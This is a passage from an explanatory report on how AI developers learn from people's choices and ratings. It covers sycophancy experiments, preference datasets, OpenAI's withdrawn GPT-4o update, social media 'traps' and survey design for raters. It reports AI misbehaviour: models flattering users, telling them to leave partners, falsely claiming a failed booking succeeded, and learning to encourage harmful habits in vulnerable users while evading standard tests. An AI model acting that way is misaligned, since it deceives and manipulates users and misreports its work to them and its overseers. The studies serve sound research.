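| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user | Affirms about as often as commercial chatbots | 9 to 15% higher quality | 13% more likely to return | Not tested |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Impartial or challenging | Supports the user's views | More support, no more information | 54.6% choose it out of three | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Baseline | 0.64 points more satisfying | Not tested | Not tested |
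| Naveed and Fain | Baseline | Sycophantic | No clear difference | Not tested | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Supports the user's leaning | 0.07 points less useful | Not tested | 1.5 points less demand |

All five rows would make sense if people's approval rises with agreement until a chatbot agrees about as much as ordinary ones do, and then levels off. Where people preferred the more agreeable chatbot, the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was one of these alternatives, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove any affirming language from the model's replies. Where the alternative was an ordinary chatbot, extra agreement did not raise approval.

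Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. They found no clear trend since 2024. They suggest companies may already have found the amount of agreement that users like best.

The difference in results may instead be due to subject matter. The experiments in which people favored sycophancy were mostly about personal conflicts and dilemmas, while the one in which they slightly disliked it was mostly about money and puzzles. People may want support with a family quarrel but not with a tax bill. If so, more flattery could still attract users who ask for personal advice. None of these studies compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one on personal problems.

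If approval does level off, people may be used to agreeable chatbots and mark down anything less friendly. They might then accept more criticism with practice. Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study gives some evidence against this. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People with the neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood over time, but the feeling grew faster among people with the sycophantic one. If habit were the only cause, the gap between the groups should have narrowed instead. Twelve conversations may be too few to change a habit, though, especially if people kept using their usual chatbots in between.

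Averages can also hide users who want opposite things. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating. Some tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas or checked its answers against a rival's, and some wrote instructions to stop the flattery. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirmation and said it helped. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, so the posts can't show how large each group is. But writing instructions takes effort, so it is better evidence of a wish for less flattery than a survey answer.

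An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by letting people with a personal problem choose an ordinary chatbot, a more agreeable one, or one that disagrees more but is just as warm. They would then have to use the chatbot they chose for the next month.

### What comparison data reward

A preference for agreement in the training data could make models sycophantic. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three public datasets. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each reply agreed with or challenged the user's claim, and to judge whether the claim deserved agreement. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human reviewers about 92 percent of the time.

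| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the share of cases in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. It is positive but small in all three datasets, and in two of them, the replies agreed equally in most comparisons. People also often preferred agreement when it was appropriate. The gap for accurate factual claims was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but a rater who prefers a reply that confirms a true claim, such as that Paris is in France, isn't rewarding flattery.

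Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is a fair summary of the three datasets together, but Chatbot Arena contains a worrying exception. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap in favor of replies that agreed was 23.4 points, larger than for accurate factual claims. The gap for such invalid claims was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred replies that pushed back.

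In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). Chatbot Arena's visitors were judging replies to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having asked. So people may be more tempted by agreement when their own behavior is at issue. But the datasets also contain different questions and different models' replies, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Asking users and outside raters to judge the same replies would test this explanation.

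A small gap could still matter after training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the formula for raters, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36 points. With the weak training penalty of 0.1 used in the earlier example about raters' working conditions, that difference would multiply the odds of an agreeable reply by about 37. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that the whole difference in reward comes from agreement, when many agreeable replies were also more accurate or better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these datasets, so their results don't show how much sycophancy the choices would produce.

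Sycophancy can come from sources other than human raters. In the same study, an AI wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favor agreement. One set penalized replies that "challenge the user's position." Small models trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with instructions that favored the opposite values. Giving a finished model a short profile of the user right before a question had a larger effect, adding 7 points on average across 14 models. A developer could therefore collect better human ratings and still end up with a sycophantic product.

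### Longer use

Users could tire of a chatbot's flattery after a month, or discover that its advice had been bad. Either would reduce demand, but researchers couldn't detect this from a single conversation. Demand could also grow if people came to rely on a chatbot that always understood them.

In the three-week study, the longest of these experiments, people with the sycophantic chatbot kept finding their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects may be smaller in everyday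 use.

But the researchers paid these participants to come back and assigned each of them a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with the sycophantic chatbot or switched to another. The chatbots also kept no memory between conversations, so they couldn't adapt to what a user liked to hear. To find out what people choose over months, researchers would have to let them switch chatbots freely and record both which ones they use and how their decisions turn out.

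## When is a choice a worse guide than an answer?

People can choose things they later regret, and their choices can fail to account for everyone else affected. A record of which chatbots people kept using can therefore be a worse guide than what they said in an interview, though the economists Friedman and Samuelson might have trusted the record more. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT largely because the users who tried it liked it, then started withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

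### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested its April update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

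The weight given to each signal can determine which reply scores higher overall. Suppose an honest reply scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 3 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply scores 1 point higher overall. If each signal has 50 percent, the flattering reply scores half a point higher, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

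OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

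Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It finished the rollout on April 25. The model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began the rollback on April 28. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

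Stated and revealed preferences were both misleading here, probably because the ratings and usage data recorded people's immediate reactions. Testers' considered opinions were better evidence, as was the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI published no figures from the user test, so it isn't clear how much people preferred the update. The failure isn't a reason to ignore users, since their feedback also helped the company notice the problem after the release.

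### People who don't get to choose

If someone in Ohio cared about the Alaskan coast, nothing they bought or sold showed it. Chatbot users produce plenty of behavioral data, but it reflects only their own interests. If a user asks for help with an angry message to a neighbor, the data doesn't show how the neighbor felt.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. Only the users, not their partners, could rate this advice, and Claude had heard only the users' side.

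*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this kind of omission among more than 1,000 American college students. Among those who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent were willing to pay something to have all participating students at their university leave it for four weeks. For Instagram, the figure was 56 percent. A company that measures a platform's value by how much people use it counts its value to these students as zero, when it is negative. This is the same mistake as leaving passive-use value out of an oil spill claim.

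### Paying for everyone to leave

Many of the students who used the platforms also wanted them gone. Bursztyn and colleagues first asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The researchers would later draw a random offer, and students would receive it only if their answers implied that they would accept it. Honesty was therefore the best strategy, since a student who would have accepted $40 but asked for $60 could miss an offer of $50.

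They then asked the students to assume that the other participants at their university would also be asked to leave. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to have all the participants, including the student answering, leave together. The table shows the average answers of current users.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
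| The student leaves and the others are asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows can both be true of the same person. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average student user. Being on TikTok with everyone else is then worth −$24, and being the only one to leave is worth −$79, which is $55 less. Each student can choose only between those two options, and staying is the better one, so no amount of data on individual choices would show that they want a campus without TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

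The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users.

The researchers had promised to carry out the joint departure only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. According to an earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), students put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45 percent. In the ticket-stub experiments, people facing such odds voted much the same way as people whose votes were certain to count. Students who thought the departure was more likely also valued the platforms more negatively, so doubt about the departure probably didn't create the result.

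The number of trapped users is less certain. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on it when money was at stake, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end. For Instagram, the average of $6 is small, and just under half of users gave it a negative value. Still, only 5 percent of students wanted a world without map apps, so they weren't just objecting to technology in general.

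It isn't clear whether chatbots trap people in this way. People mostly use them alone, so they have less reason to fear missing out. But a student might use AI for coursework mainly because classmates do, and still look like a satisfied customer. Researchers could test this by asking what students would pay for their whole class to stop.

### Choosing now and regretting it later

People's choices can also conflict with what they wanted earlier or will want later. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it.

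Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 78 percent of people with the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, the group with the tool used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the group without it, or 16 percent less. People would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Anyone can put down a phone for free, so paying for a limit makes sense mainly for people who expect that they will later want more screen time than they now want themselves to have.

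The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using an app therefore seems to make people want it more later.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22-minute figure is more reliable because the researchers measured it directly, while the 48-minute figure depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how habits fade. Both figures come from volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a limit button hidden in a settings menu would probably reduce use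 less.

Social media may still benefit its users overall. In a later summary, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform may be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. Bursztyn and colleagues object that earlier estimates of such benefits, including one by Allcott and others, leave out the harm a platform does to people who don't use it.

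Setting a limit is also a choice, so the experiment shows that the same person can choose one thing in the morning and another at night, not that choices are useless. An observer who counts minutes treats the night choice as the person's real preference. The data can't prove that this is wrong, but when people keep paying for a limit, that is good evidence that they would rather stick to it.

Chatbot ratings have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three.

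When the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, users who had come to believe something false still rated it above average, while users who had judged or acted against their own values rated it well below average. The method partly explains the low ratings. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition," and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

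But this also suggests that ratings fail when users don't know the consequences of a conversation at the time they rate it. For example, a user might send a message that the AI wrote, rate the conversation well, and regret the message the next morning. The developer would still record a success, as it would if the user never found out that a belief they took from the conversation was false.

The study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for computer code don't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some people may really want to hand over their decisions.

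They tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models had learned the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and kept the replies the reward model scored highest. This selection made replies that took over the user's judgment neither much more nor much less common. The reward model therefore didn't discourage such replies, but it also didn't favor them as strongly as the thumbs ratings suggest.

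### Systems that change what people want

So far, the system has not affected the preferences it learns from. Stuart Russell and others had warned that an AI trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this into a mathematical model in which the AI's actions can change how a person scores it.

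In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them at first, and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, the scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the AI's goal is to maximize the total of Bob's scores at the time he gives them, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Bob honestly reports what he wants at each step. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period have roughly this goal.

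Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would solve the problem in this case. But if Bob already believed the theories when training began, the AI would keep showing them to him even if he might otherwise have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Every rule either rewarded some kinds of unwanted influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

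The scores alone aren't enough to tell which influence is unwanted. The same scores could describe someone who hates running, gets talked into it by an AI and comes to love it. Most people would call the AI helpful in that case but manipulative in Bob's.

This argument is about what training rewards, and it doesn't show that real systems learn the rewarded behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a related risk by training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

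In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use with the model as if it were a therapist. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them and encourage those habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the change.

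These users were easy to identify in the simulation because the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their background descriptions, but gullibility is harder to detect in real people. The model also learned mainly to exploit weaknesses that users already had, rather than to change what they wanted. The result is good evidence that an average rating can hide harm to a few people, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

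Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, provide direct evidence that talking to an AI changes people's later choices. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them one of the two for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

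Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Their preferences shifted toward AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations became personal.

Because the shorter experiments randomized who talked to the AI, they are strong evidence that exposure itself changes what people choose. The change may not be bad. People who expected an awkward conversation may have learned that it wasn't one, and nobody had trained the AI to win them over. But a developer who counts return visits can't tell this kind of learning from growing dependence, because both bring people back.

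An AI system can change how people relate to it without adapting to them individually. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some chatbots used past conversations or survey answers to personalize their advice, and others didn't. Several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization, though personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

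General wishes about AI may be more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had written instructions for an AI about 22 months earlier, in the PRISM study. Of 530 people, 92 percent agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. However, they were shown the old answer first, and agreeing with it is easier than thinking the question through again. The figure would be more convincing if they had first written a new answer from memory. Even so, a developer can compare an instruction that someone wrote before using a system for months with that person's current behavior, which the system may have influenced.

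### One choice, two opposite goals

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan, gets one reply full of praise and one that points out a fatal flaw, and picks the praise. The choice has at least two possible explanations.

| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What the user picks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, even if it is undeserved | Correctly recognizes which reply gives it | The praise |
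| An honest verdict | Mistakes the praise for an honest verdict | The praise |

The second explanation is plausible, since people in the sycophancy experiments often called a flattering chatbot "objective." The user would make the same pick under either explanation, but a developer who believed the first would train the AI to flatter this user, while one who believed the second would train it to criticize.

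Watching the user make a hundred similar choices wouldn't help if the user made the same mistake each time. The formula for raters shows why, because it multiplies the scores by β, the rater's reliability. If praise scores 1 point higher and β is 1, the user picks it about 73 percent of the time. The user picks it just as often if praise scores 1 point lower and β is −1, meaning that the user tends to pick the worse reply. Developers assume that β is positive, which is usually sensible, but the picks alone can't confirm it.

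Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result, that any behavior is compatible with any goal, given a suitable theory of how the person turns goals into actions. When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity isn't enough here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. For example, "this person wants X and always does what best achieves it" is hardly simpler than "this person wants the opposite of X and always does what least achieves it."

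Behavior reveals people's values only when combined with a theory of their mistakes, and that theory has to come from somewhere other than the behavior. A developer who treats every click as a correct choice is also relying on a theory, which is that users don't make mistakes.

Asking people what they want has the same problem, because speaking is also behavior. Someone who says "I want honest criticism" may be lying or wrong about themselves. But trusting the statement requires the developer to assume that the user was sincere and knew what they wanted, while trusting the user's choice requires assuming that they recognized which reply was honest. If the statement and the choice agree, the conclusion is safer, since both assumptions would have to fail in the same direction for it to be wrong. If they conflict, the developer can look for the mistake, for instance by showing the user the same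 two replies again after an investor has rejected the plan.

### Ranking posts by what people say they want

If behavior can mislead in these ways, one remedy is to train a system on people's answers instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried this with posts on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering for at least two minutes.

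In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see posts like each one.

Twitter's ranking showed people posts that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological list. People said they liked its posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political posts, at least, the ranking that kept people on the platform longer was a worse match for what they said they wanted to see.

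Milli and colleagues then made a third list of the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

But the list achieved this mostly by removing posts from the other political side. The feed had less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new list didn't significantly change how people felt about either side. So ranking by stated preference could leave people in a more one-sided feed that is just as hostile to their opponents.

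This happened because the new list was still based only on the reader's wishes. Readers may sincerely want to see insults about their opponents, and nobody asked the opponents. Asking readers what they want can correct for impulsive clicking, but it doesn't account for other people who are affected and have no say.

The result might be different on a real platform, which has far more than 20 posts to choose from. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if the platform had any to show them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between posts a reader liked equally by favoring those without hostility toward the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without making the list more one-sided. But it depended on someone's judgment that hostility was bad for society, which could not be learned from readers' clicks or answers.

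### What choices still do better

The oldest defense of revealed preference, that choices are hard to fake, holds only when people have to give something up to make them. People can tell a pollster that they want less screen time without meaning it, but paying $4.20 for a time limit is harder to dismiss. People give up almost nothing when they click or leave a thumbs-up, so these choices are closer to survey answers than to purchases.

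Choices are also plentiful. Williams and colleagues point out that developers get user feedback for free but have to pay raters. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so a ranking based only on answers would have little data for most posts. But collecting more choices can't correct a mistake that most users share, such as enjoying flattery before they know its consequences.

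The best defense of relying on choices is that people are entitled to make their own. Anyone who overrules a choice has to decide that the person is mistaken, and may be wrong or have interests of their own. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 42 percent of people didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers estimated that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of people, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A single cap would have cut phone time for people who were happy with theirs. The limits tool avoided this by letting people decide in advance for themselves.

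After withdrawing its update, OpenAI still called thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful" and observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because flattery and good advice can both earn one. Developers could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find failures and be more careful about training a model to earn a thumbs-up.

How far to trust a choice depends on what the person knew when making it and who else it affected. A programmer who keeps an AI's code after running it has seen whether it works, and is usually the one affected if it doesn't. That choice is probably better evidence than the programmer's answer to a survey about coding assistants. Someone who sends a breakup message that an AI wrote hasn't yet seen the result, and the person who receives it had no part in the choice.

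## How should people be asked what AI should do?

Developers can't learn everything from people's choices, so they still have to ask questions. Economists have published detailed advice on how to do that. Arrow and colleagues wrote guidelines in 1993 for surveys that a court might rely on, and Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) revised the advice in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* after two decades of further research. They still recommend framing a question about a public good as a vote, where a vote is realistic, but they no longer prefer personal interviews, because every way of reaching people has its own drawbacks.

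Both sets of guidelines are about valuing things such as coastlines and health risks. The AI counterparts and verdicts in the table are inferences from the reasons behind each guideline.

| Guideline for surveys | AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Draw respondents at random | Random samples for consultations, and raters chosen for what they know | Carries over with changes |
| Pretest the questionnaire | Try out the rating instructions on a few raters | Carries over |
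| Ask for a yes-or-no vote, not an amount | Vote on a specific rule with a stated cost | Carries over for rules, but not for ratings |
| Remind people of their budget and of substitutes | Say what a behavior would cost and what else would do the job | Carries over with changes |
| Offer a no-answer option | Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" | Carries over |
| Ask follow-up questions on understanding | Ask some raters what they took the reply to mean | Carries over |
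| Run a scope test | Vary the number of people harmed | Carries over with changes |

### Who to ask

Arrow and colleagues considered random sampling essential. If researchers draw about 1,000 people at random and ask a yes-or-no question, the result will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the whole population's answer. A sample of volunteers has no such margin, however large it is. Johnston and colleagues point out that most internet surveys use panels of volunteers, and that matching them to the population by age or income doesn't remove differences that nobody recorded. A consultation on AI rules should therefore invite people at random, including people who don't use AI, because the rules can affect them too.

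Someone also has to decide which population to survey. A survey about the Nestucca oil spill covered only Washington and British Columbia, possibly because agencies of that state and province sponsored it. The population is harder to define for a chatbot with users in most countries. A company that sells a product worldwide but consults only Americans leaves out the views of its users elsewhere.

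Random sampling is less suitable for choosing raters. Most people can't spot a wrong drug dose, so a representative sample of raters would mostly miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the people a harm would affect most directly, since they often know more about it. For example, if most raters don't recognize an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will approve a reply that contains one.

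### Writing the question

For most surveys, Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups and, where possible, a pilot study, both with people like those who will take the final survey. A developer could do something similar in a few days by watching a handful of raters think aloud as they work through 20 replies. This is worth doing even when nobody complains about the instructions because, as Arrow and colleagues pointed out, many people who don't understand a question well still answer it without apparent difficulty.

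They recommended a yes-or-no vote because people rarely have to put a price on a public good, so someone asked to name an amount may react to trivial details of the question. A rater's choice between two replies looks like a vote, but it has no price attached and the rater gives nothing up. Raters therefore lack the incentives that make a vote on a tax informative.

A consultation could come closer to a real vote. Suppose a company is considering a filter that blocks dangerous questions about painkillers but also some questions from patients. It could ask several groups to vote on the filter, telling one group that it would wrongly block 1 in 100 patients' questions, and others 1 in 10 or 1 in 3, much as the Alaska survey varied the tax. The share voting yes in each group would show how many wrongly blocked questions people would accept. This would work best if participants believed the company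 would act on the result.

The blocked questions in this example play the same role as a budget reminder. Arrow and colleagues wrote that even the best surveys did not yet adequately remind people of other things they could spend money on. They wanted the reminder to be "more than perfunctory, but less than overwhelming." People may overspend on the one problem in front of them if a survey mentions too few alternatives, or spread their money over programs that nobody could provide if it mentions too many. Substitutes matter for AI too, because refusing a request prevents less harm if the user can find the same instructions with a search engine.

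A no-answer option may be more important for people rating AI replies than for survey respondents. Arrow and colleagues report that on most attitude questions, close to a quarter of people choose "don't know" if a survey offers it but give an opinion if it doesn't. They wanted surveys to include the option. Johnston and colleagues think a survey can often do without it, partly because studies have found that undecided people tend to vote no when they have to choose. A no vote leaves things as they are, so it is a cautious way to count someone who is unsure. Two AI replies offer no such default, so a rater who has no view but has to pick one may pick the longer one.

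The drawback of a "can't judge" button is that a rater could click it to finish sooner. Arrow and colleagues proposed asking people why they chose not to answer, so researchers could tell indifference from boredom or a need for more information. Developers could ask this whenever a rater clicks the button, which would also make clicking it slower than making an honest choice.

Follow-up questions can change how we interpret an answer. Someone who voted against the Alaska plan because they thought the oil companies should pay for it was not saying that the coast was worthless. Similarly, a rater may mark down a good reply about alcohol because they assumed the user was a child.

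However, Arrow and colleagues warned that if researchers exclude enough people, such as those who misunderstood a question, the remaining sample may consist of interested and specially instructed "quasi-experts." This is another reason to rewrite a confusing question instead of removing the people it confused.

### A scope test for raters

Arrow and colleagues would judge a survey unreliable if its answers didn't vary enough with the scope of what it asked about, and they put the burden of proof on its designers. Johnston and colleagues don't want any single test to decide whether a study is valid. If AI ratings fail a scope test, researchers should therefore look more closely at the question before discarding the ratings.

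Suppose an AI gives a water company bad advice and people fall ill. One group of 400 raters reads that 10 people fell ill, and another group of 400 reads that 10,000 did. Both score the harm from 0 to 100. The means are 62 and 65, and the standard deviation in each group is 25. The standard error of the difference between the means is

25 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.8

The difference of 3 points is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so the raters may not have responded to the number of victims at all.

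With 4,000 raters in each group and the same means, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 and the difference would be highly significant. But the response would be no more adequate, because raters would still add only 3 points for 9,990 more victims.

It is hard to say how much scores should rise with the number of victims, because the scale stops at 100. A score of 62 can't become 62,000 when there are a thousand times as many victims, so even a rater who cares equally about every victim can add at most 38 points. That rater might instead add the same number of points for each tenfold increase, with 0 for one victim and 100 for a billion. Each tenfold increase would then add about 11 points, and going from 10 victims to 10,000 would add 33. The small study is precise enough to rule out an increase that large, but it can't show whether raters responded to the number of victims at all.

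However, nobody told the raters to use the scale this way. Some may have taken "how harmful?" to mean how ill each victim was, in which case equal scores would be correct. A pretest should reveal this. The developer should also choose an illness that raters score near the middle of the scale. If the victims died, both groups might average 95, leaving little room for a difference.

To help with the upper limit, Arrow and colleagues proposed that the government agree on the damage from a few standard oil spills, from small to large. Surveys would then ask people whether they would pay more to prevent a new spill than to prevent Standard Spill A, or an amount between what they would pay for B and for C. The proposal drew on the experience of market researchers, who had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. AI developers could have experts agree on the severity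 of a dozen reference failures and ask raters to place each new failure among them. If a failure were worse than all of them, the experts could add a worse reference case. Raters would need time to learn the cases, so the method makes most sense for serious harms.

The researchers rejected the simpler approach of asking each respondent about several sizes of spill, because the survey would then have drawn attention to size and people would have responded to it only for that reason. Developers can use both approaches by having raters score cases separately and then compare them side by side. If the number of victims affects only the side-by-side comparisons, people care about it but overlook it when they see one case at a time. Ratings of single replies would then train the AI to overlook it too.

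### Easier than valuing a coast

Raters can read the reply they are judging, which gives them an advantage over the people who answered the Alaska survey. Those people had to take an interviewer's word for what the oil had done and what the escort ships would do. Arrow and colleagues worried about respondents who privately think oil spills are seldom as bad as reported, because they are in effect answering a different question. Raters still have to imagine what the user will do with the reply.

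Developers can also repeat a question cheaply, whereas Arrow and colleagues expected the expense of a good survey to limit the method to major oil spills. They recommended surveying separate samples at different times, and thought a clear trend in the answers would cast doubt on the result. A developer can run such a survey every month, but a trend would not necessarily make the answers unreliable, because people's views of AI may change for good reasons as they learn more about it.

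Nobody can look up the value of a coast, but developers can test some ratings against the facts by running a piece of code or checking a proof. If raters choose a confident wrong answer in 30 percent of the cases that developers can check, their picks on similar questions without a known answer deserve less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether such checks will make human feedback less important over time. They argue that people's judgments remain central to safety training and personalization, where there is often no correct answer.

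### What training does to a small error

A more serious difference is that a court would have used the Alaska figure only once, so a figure a third too high would have made the bill a third too high. A developer uses people's ratings to train a reward model, then trains an AI to find replies that the model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, explains that this moves the AI toward replies that were rare or absent among those people rated. The reward model's scores for those replies are mostly guesses.

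Suppose users hold a false belief, and an AI corrects them in half of its replies and agrees with them in the other half. The reward model gives every correction 1 point. It gives the most charming tenth of the agreeing replies 4 points and the rest 0. Corrections average 1 point and agreeing replies average 0.4. Anyone who used the scores once, as a survey result, would conclude that raters prefer to see false beliefs corrected.

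The table shows the results of the earlier rule for an ideally trained model at several strengths of the penalty λ. The rule multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities.

| Penalty (λ) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

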